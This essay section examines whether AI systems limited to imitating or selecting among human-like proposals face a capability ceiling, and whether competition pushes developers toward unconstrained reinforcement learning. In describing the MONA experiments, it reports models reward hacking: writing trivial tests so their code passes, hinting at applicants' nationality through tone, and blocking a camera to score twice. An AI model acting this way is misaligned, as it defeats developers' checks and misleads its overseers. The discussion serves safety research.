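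1. People who study a subject for years permanently change their brains, and each new concept builds on earlier ones.
2. After training, an imitator's weights are fixed. It can change only its temporary internal state and the text in its context window, which is the text it can read at one time.
3. In practice, a network with fixed weights can't reproduce what a different learning system does over millions of changes to its own weights.

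So an imitator can copy a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month's course in a subject the training data covers, but not someone who spends years creating a new field.

To illustrate the third premise, Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches an RL program learn the video game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The transformer may learn to play as the program did, but Byrnes doubts it would go on to discover better strategies, as the program would with more training. He accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would do so, because it could consider every possible program and would eventually find the learning algorithm. The limit is therefore a practical one that applies to today's networks. One commenter thought the argument was about transformers and had little to do with imitation, since the same limit would hold however the weights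 were set.

In Byrnes's main thought experiment, researchers remove linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training data. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window and ask hard questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. The concepts in linear algebra depend on each other, and one can't understand eigenvectors, for example, without first understanding how matrices multiply. To write each token, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and it would have to build up all those concepts within that one pass. It starts the next token with the same weights, so it understands the textbook no better than before. A human student would also find the first page unintelligible to begin with, but several weeks of study would change her, and she would then read it differently.

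Commenters replied that the model can take notes. In a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, but each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to how it processes text, and build on that explanation to learn the next concept. The internal records that a transformer keeps of earlier text might then largely substitute for changes to its weights. RL could train the model to write notes that help it later.

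Byrnes answered that notes only make the textbook longer. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass, no textbook with notes can either. He added that a student who sent her finished notebook back in time to herself would still need weeks to learn the subject.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much understanding written text can convey. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state that produced it has thousands of numbers. But thousands of tokens can carry a lot of information, and people have taught each other linear algebra through books and lectures. The notes also don't have to explain the whole subject at once if the model can use a short definition without following its derivation. Byrnes's reply seems too quick on this point, although it may describe current models correctly.

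Two tests come fairly close to the thought experiment. In the first, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained language models on text published before 1931 and gave them a Python programming test, with some example functions in the prompt and 100 attempts per problem. The models solved far fewer problems than similar ones trained on web text, but they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

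This is about what Byrnes would predict, but the test was much harsher than his. Levine and colleagues gave the models examples instead of textbooks, and their largest model has only 13 billion parameters.

The other test, *CL-bench* (2026), consists of 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn something new from the text it receives. The material includes fictional legal systems, new financial instruments and invented game rules, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. The best model in the original evaluation, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and developers have released much stronger models since. But even a perfect score wouldn't refute Byrnes's argument about wholly new concepts, because an invented legal system still consists of familiar things such as courts and penalties.

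Commenters cited papers in which imitators appeared to learn how to learn, but Byrnes thinks those imitators learned their teachers' strategies rather than their teachers' method of improving. As a better test, he suggested recording an RL program while it learns, stopping well before it reaches its best play, and training an imitator on the recording. If the imitator then kept improving past anything in the recording, it would have learned how to learn. One commenter reported a small success with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network had learned from 50-step runs to imitate a method for choosing among slot machines, and it continued to learn correctly up to step 100. That task requires only a few running averages, so the result is weak evidence about whether an imitator could invent a field of mathematics.

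Even if Byrnes is right, a generator with fixed weights can achieve a lot by combining concepts it already has. He doesn't count new combinations as learning, and he explicitly declines to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence. Some of his critics think much of AI research needs few new concepts. FunSearch found its record cap set with a fixed-weight model, using stored programs rather like notes.

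Developers could also retrain the generator on the best proposals the selector has found. Byrnes agrees that this would be real continual learning, though he doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to acquire useful new concepts. It would also be a form of RL, and after enough rounds the generator would be imitating the selector's choices more than it imitated humans.

### When the overseer can't follow the idea

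Byrnes makes a separate point about schemes in which a learned copy of a human overseer judges the AI's plans. If the AI is designing new nanotechnology, it may consider a physical effect that the overseer has never heard of. The copy can't evaluate a plan based on that effect, because the overseer couldn't. This limits the selector even if the generator has no limit at all. (Byrnes also worries about what this would cost in performance.)

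People can often recognize a good idea that they couldn't have had themselves, especially if someone explains it. The selector is therefore limited by what the overseer can come to understand, which is more than the overseer could invent. A human overseer can spend a month studying an unfamiliar idea before judging it. But if Byrnes's first argument is correct, a model of the overseer with fixed weights can't do this, so replacing the human with the model lowers the ceiling most for the most original proposals.

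Some judgments don't require much understanding of the subject. Byrnes describes people who admire an honest mentor and avoid dishonest plans because they imagine the mentor disapproving. The mentor can play this role for a physicist without knowing any physics. A copied overseer might similarly reject deceptive plans in a field it doesn't understand, if it can recognize the deception. It still couldn't tell which honest plans would work.

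A selector that judges proposals by their results doesn't need to understand them. Engineers can use a wind tunnel to rank two wing designs that nobody can explain. The generator can then propose anything that can be tested, however strange, as long as someone is willing to try it.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had worked on the elliptic-curve records, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann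 Hypothesis* (2026). Four days after the release, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier reported the result that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

These proofs refute the housewarming-party argument as it applies to current AI systems. A system that starts by learning from human text can go on to prove what mathematicians had failed to prove for over 160 years.

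The proofs are much weaker evidence about imitation. The models had also been trained with RL, which can make them often propose steps that a human imitator hardly ever would. A mathematician could plausibly have written each step, but nobody seems to have measured how likely a base model would be to produce those steps. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proofs don't show that a system has passed Hubinger and colleagues' limit, because a large group of excellent mathematicians might have found them with enough time.

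How these proofs bear on Byrnes's argument depends on whether they needed new concepts, which a computer check can't settle. If Claude's weights stayed fixed during the work, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence for his critics, because a proof of that length contains long chains of results that depend on earlier ones, and the model would have had to keep track of them in writing. Byrnes could reply that the proof combines concepts mathematicians already had. Before these proofs appeared, he noted that mathematicians saw few useful new concepts in the work of language models.

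He had also objected to an earlier AI system for mathematics because it relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people made progress in mathematics for centuries without such a tool. The same objection applies here, and it matters more for selection than for mathematics. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we don't know how to formally verify most of what we would want from a powerful AI. Without formal verification, the selector has to rely on human judgment or a model of it. Maier notes that many researchers had expected the matrix multiplication exponent to be 2. A selector trained on their opinions might well have ranked a correct proof of 9/4 below a plausible but wrong argument for 2.

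## Whether a ceiling would push developers toward unconstrained optimization

A ceiling on human-like proposals would matter commercially if other systems could get past it. Some researchers expect competition to finish the scheme off. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system that selects among human-like proposals can't get past a certain level.
2. A system trained without that constraint can, at a price customers will pay.
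3. Customers and investors go to whichever system performs better.
4. Developers who keep the constraint lose business to those who don't, so they drop it.

The first three steps are empirical claims, and they may be true of some tasks and false of others. The strongest systems in Go and programming contests had used RL or learned from models that probably had. There is much less evidence about tasks like planning or giving advice, where nobody has a good way to measure performance. The third step is about markets, where buyers care about reliability and price as well as capability. The fourth follows from the others only if nothing, such as a law, stops developers from switching to unconstrained optimization.

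Even without a ceiling, the scheme could lose out because of its running costs. If two systems do the same job and one costs a hundred times as much to run, few customers will choose it.

### What selection costs

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn bases the argument on cost. The paper considers a quantilizer built from a language model. The developer prompts the model to describe how a good person would do a task, draws about 1/q answers and keeps the best. This adds about log2(1/q) bits of selection and multiplies the running cost by 1/q. The table assumes each answer costs one cent.

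| Fraction kept (q) | Answers drawn | Bits of selection | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 3.3 | $0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | $10,000 |

Going from 10 bits of selection to 20 takes a thousand times as much compute per question. Jermyn concludes that selection probably can't compete with using bigger models and training them for longer.

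AlphaCode's history supports this. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode did with a million. Even if each AlphaCode 2 sample had taken 100 times as much compute, the system would have matched AlphaCode's result with a hundredth of the total compute.

A better model also costs money to train, but only once. Suppose a company can either draw 1,000 answers per question at a cent each and select the best, or spend $50 million on a model that gives equally good answers for 5 cents. The better model is cheaper once the company has answered about 5 million questions, which a popular service would do quickly. For a thousand questions, selection costs $10,000 and the new model more than $50 million. Selection therefore suits problems like FunSearch's search for a large cap set, where a single answer justified drawing a million samples.

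One commenter on Jermyn's post suggested that developers might avoid the running cost by training a student model on the selected answers, provided they had solved the safety problem. In the example above, 100,000 selected answers would cost $1 million, and the student could then answer each new question for about a cent.

The student model saves money by replacing the original generator, but this replacement also weakens the original guarantee. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers makes any given answer at most 1,000 times as likely. If the student reproduces the selected answers perfectly and the developer then chooses the best of 1,000 answers from the student, that limit rises to a million. A real student will also make mistakes, including some that the original model might never have made.

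Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that the work it learns to treat as typical slowly improves. Jermyn granted that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a deceptive AI. But this did little to reassure him, because he found it plausible that a continuous path leads from a median human to a very dangerous model.

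### Training and performance competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls a method training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system can do what people want advanced AI for. The student model in the example moves some of the cost of running the product into training.

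Hubinger applied both tests to imitative amplification, a form of Christiano's bootstrapping in which a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. He thought its training would probably be competitive for highly cognitive tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Training could also be uncompetitive if the safety checks he wanted to add were too hard to pass.

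The method's performance would depend on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. With perfect training, the model would answer as a huge tree of humans would, with each person passing parts of the question to others. If some tasks need flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, the method won't be performance-competitive on them.

In 2020, imitation seemed cheaper than RL. Hubinger warned that RL in complex environments could be far more expensive than language modeling, because it learns little from each example and needs a constant supply of new ones. He added that this difference wouldn't matter if nobody could build anything powerful without RL.

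### The pressure to take people out

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gives a more general version of the competition argument. A tool AI only makes predictions or suggestions, and people decide what to do with them, whereas an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs for two reasons.

One reason is economic. If human review takes half the time needed for a decision, improving the rest of the process can't make decisions more than twice as fast. As the AI gets better, human review accounts for more of the delay and may also start to make the results worse.

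Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, even players who weren't grandmasters added a lot by choosing among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, such as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

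In the middle period, the human was the kind of selector this scheme relies on, and was useful for some years. But chess programs can look ahead and compare their moves with the result of a game, so a person adds little once the program judges positions better than they do. Someone choosing among company policies may stay useful for much longer.

The other reason is that the ability to act makes a system better at learning and reasoning. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, so with enough training it should never do worse.

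Both arguments apply only partly to selection among human-like proposals. A learned selector can work as fast as the generator, so the objection about slow reviewers doesn't apply to it, though it makes the errors described earlier. An agent can also be limited to actions a human might take. One reply to Branwen is that tools and agents will specialize, with large models trained on fixed data doing most of the intellectual work and agents built on top of them.

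Byrnes thinks pure imitation limits capability so severely that it ruins any plan that depends on it, because people keep learning and a fixed imitator doesn't. The person who proposed one such plan replied that better algorithms could imitate people over longer periods, including how they learn. Byrnes warned against getting this ability by adding RL afterwards. In his example, a program learns Pac-Man from players who are nice to the ghosts, but soon stops being nice to them if RL then trains it to raise its score.

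The plan's author said he meant a system trained only to imitate. Byrnes then asked why, if one could build that, running a million copies of a person at a hundred times normal speed wouldn't be enough. The author replied that nobody knows how to imitate a person faithfully through a thousand years of thought. Running copies for shorter periods would be powerful, he said, but presumably still much less capable than easier options. Both expected pure imitation to be at a disadvantage, but they disagreed about whether one could safely reduce that disadvantage.

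### Why OpenAI and DeepSeek turned to RL

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, the model behind the o1-ioi system described earlier. OpenAI said that RL had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. Performance kept improving with more RL and with more time to think. OpenAI also said that the limits on scaling up this kind of training differ substantially from the limits on training models to predict text, which gave it a second way to improve its models.

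The announcement also gives results for voting. The table shows the share of problems solved on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest.

| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting added 4 points to GPT-4o's score, while o1 scored 65 points higher with a single answer. That difference would weigh heavily in a company's spending decisions. The comparison somewhat understates what selection can do, since voting discards rare correct answers. GPT-4o was also not trained purely to imitate humans. OpenAI still used selection with o1, which reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 of its answers.

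Researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 model in January 2025, came closer to giving the ceiling itself as a reason. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that written human reasoning is slow to collect and brings in human biases. They also say that a model trained to copy it is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and can't explore better ways of reasoning that aren't human-like.

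They therefore began RL directly on a base model and rewarded correct final answers in the required format, without judging the reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same AIME problems with one answer. (Whether RL gave it new abilities or made rare successes common is the dispute described earlier, but a customer who wants one good answer benefits either way.)

Other developers paid attention to R1, which a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called "quite influential" among AI researchers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about agents, explaining that AI companies build them because it makes business sense and users want them.

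In mathematics and programming, these decisions support the first two steps of the competition argument. They are weaker evidence for the last step, since neither company was giving up a safety scheme based on human-like proposals. OpenAI presented o1's written reasoning as good for safety because people could monitor it.

DeepSeek's next decision also complicates the third step. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished R1, Guo and colleagues added thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. An intermediate version trained on these fell to 59.0% on AIME, though further training brought R1 to 79.8%. They also rewarded the model for keeping to one language because people preferred the result, even though this slightly reduced its performance. On AlpacaEval, a test of which answers users would prefer, R1 scored 87.6% and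 R1-Zero 24.7%.

DeepSeek was therefore willing to give up a little performance for something more human-like. But it wanted readable answers, which RL can reward directly and customers can see for themselves. Customers are less likely to pay for a system that would never take an action no human would propose, because they can't easily check whether it has that property.

### Starting from human ideas

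If human proposals were an especially good place to start, developers would have a commercial reason to keep using them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested that premise in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a paper from a fellowship program at Anthropic. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix faults such as deception or flattery in small language models. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

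The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid the researchers $150.

That comparison favors the agents because they could test and revise their methods and the people couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is probably luck.

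In a second, more relevant experiment, the agents in 30 runs started from one of the human ideas and were free to drop it after a fair trial, while the agents in 30 other runs chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents working together five different human ideas didn't help either.

This counts against the hope that the benefits of human proposals will outweigh their drawbacks, but it doesn't show that proposals have to stop being human-like. Every agent had read the same human research, and most stayed close to it. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach.

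Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that could use only methods a language model judged sufficiently novel. These agents' winning methods were rated more novel than the human ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks as the unrestricted agents' methods. In broader tests of behavior, the novel method was much better for one fault and worse for the other. Moving away from familiar ideas brought no reliable advantage, though two runs are too few to settle much.

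All of these tasks had automatic scores. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to judge.

### When people are the only judges

Unconstrained optimization needs a measurable objective. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* notes that reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can verify the answer, and less well for matching readers' subjective preferences. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

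DeepSeek ran into the same limit. Guo and colleagues say reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that a model trained long enough against a learned judge may find ways to exploit it. In R1's final stage of RL, they used rewards based on human preferences for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its developers want. For tasks without a reliable reward, they relied on human-written data and only a few hundred steps of RL.

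The second step of the competition argument may fail for tasks where nobody can recognize an answer better than the best human one. A developer can't train a system to produce such an answer, and customers can't tell that they should pay more for it. An optimizer would be more likely to learn to impress the judges. This protects systems that imitate humans from competition only until there is a better test. For example, if a company judged advertisements by sales instead of by its managers' opinions, a system trained on sales could beat one that imitates good copywriters.

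In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) draws a similar distinction between kinds of research. Some research improves a number that anyone can check, some resembles ordinary experimental science, and some is conceptual, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He expects conceptual research to be the hardest to automate safely. He also points out that poor evaluation slows the automation of other valuable work, including research on making AI more capable, so companies will put a lot of effort into improving evaluation.

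### Enough human-level work

A ceiling near the best human level might still be high enough for useful alignment research. Carlsmith thinks people should first aim for AI that can safely do this research at least as well as top human experts, and then use it to help make stronger systems safe. He calls such an AI an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the researcher Jan Leike. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and it would speed up the rest of the work.

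Ten thousand copies of an expert, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of work in a year. Not all of it would be useful, since some experiments take months no matter how many researchers there are. But a company might well prefer that much expert labor to a few answers from a stronger system that it doesn't trust.

Running many copies of a human-level system helps less against a competitor with a more capable system, because the same number of copies of that system would presumably get more done. The developer of the human-level system also needs time to use it. Carlsmith lists too little time and too little investment among the ways his plan could fail, and says that restraint in developing more capable AI remains extremely important.

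### MONA, a design in between

Developers don't have to choose between imitating humans and optimizing for results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a Google DeepMind method that uses reinforcement learning but limits how far ahead the training optimizes.

In ordinary RL, an action becomes more likely if it leads to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why it worked. With MONA, training maximizes only

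reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step,

where the approval is a prediction of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes it without seeing what actually happens. The agent can therefore learn steps that no person would have suggested, but only if the overseer can see their value in advance. This moves the limit from what people can propose to what they can recognize.

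Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small experiments:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary RL, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high and its programs did badly on separate tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better.
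- **Judging loans.** A model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.
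- **Moving boxes.** An agent had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that then ended the task. By blocking the camera, it could push in two boxes and score twice. Looking further ahead made the agent more likely to do this. But when the approval was inaccurate, it needed to look further ahead to do the task well at all.

In the first experiment, on coding, MONA gave users a better product, but a developer who looked only at the measured score would have chosen ordinary RL. In the second, on loans, the predictions were actually less accurate without using nationality, so a lender that cared only about accuracy would have had a reason to switch to ordinary RL.

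The paper also proves that MONA can match or beat imitation. Suppose training works perfectly and the overseer approves each action according to how well an expert would do after it. The agent then chooses the next step that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. It can do better if the expert ever chooses a worse step.

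But the overseer has to predict that result without trying it out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan experiment on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hints about nationality reappeared. The overseer therefore can't judge moves by simulating games, which did much to make AlphaGo strong. The researchers say a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because its value surprised even experts.

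*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* doesn't recommend its method for current systems. It argues that monitoring is enough for now and that MONA may become necessary when AI systems can hide their misbehavior from monitors. Waiting may be sensible, but companies would then have to accept lower performance just when their systems were becoming most valuable. The experiments used either two-step tasks or a toy world of boxes, so nobody yet knows how much performance a commercial product would lose.

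### Changing the incentive

Rules could make the constraint worth keeping even if it reduces performance. Suppose an unconstrained system earns a company an extra $100 million a year but has a 2% annual chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, so the constraint is more profitable, but only if the company has to pay for the damage. If the company is worth only $2 billion, liability won't be enough to deter it, because it can't lose more than it has and its expected loss is only $40 million a year. A government would then need to require insurance or ban the riskier system.

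If all the leading developers agreed to the same constraint, none would lose customers to another by keeping it, though customers would still get a less capable product. Each developer would also gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the others would need a way to check. Carlsmith doubts that the world could easily sustain a long global pause in AI development. A shared limit on training methods would restrict developers less than a pause, but may be harder to verify.

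Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". His essay cites the US military, which had insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones. He writes that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

A rule would also have to define "unconstrained". If it banned only RL, a developer could still train a model on solutions generated by another company's RL-trained system, as NVIDIA did in the last stage of preparing its contest model. To keep proposals human-like, inspectors would need to know where the training data came from as well as how the developer used it.
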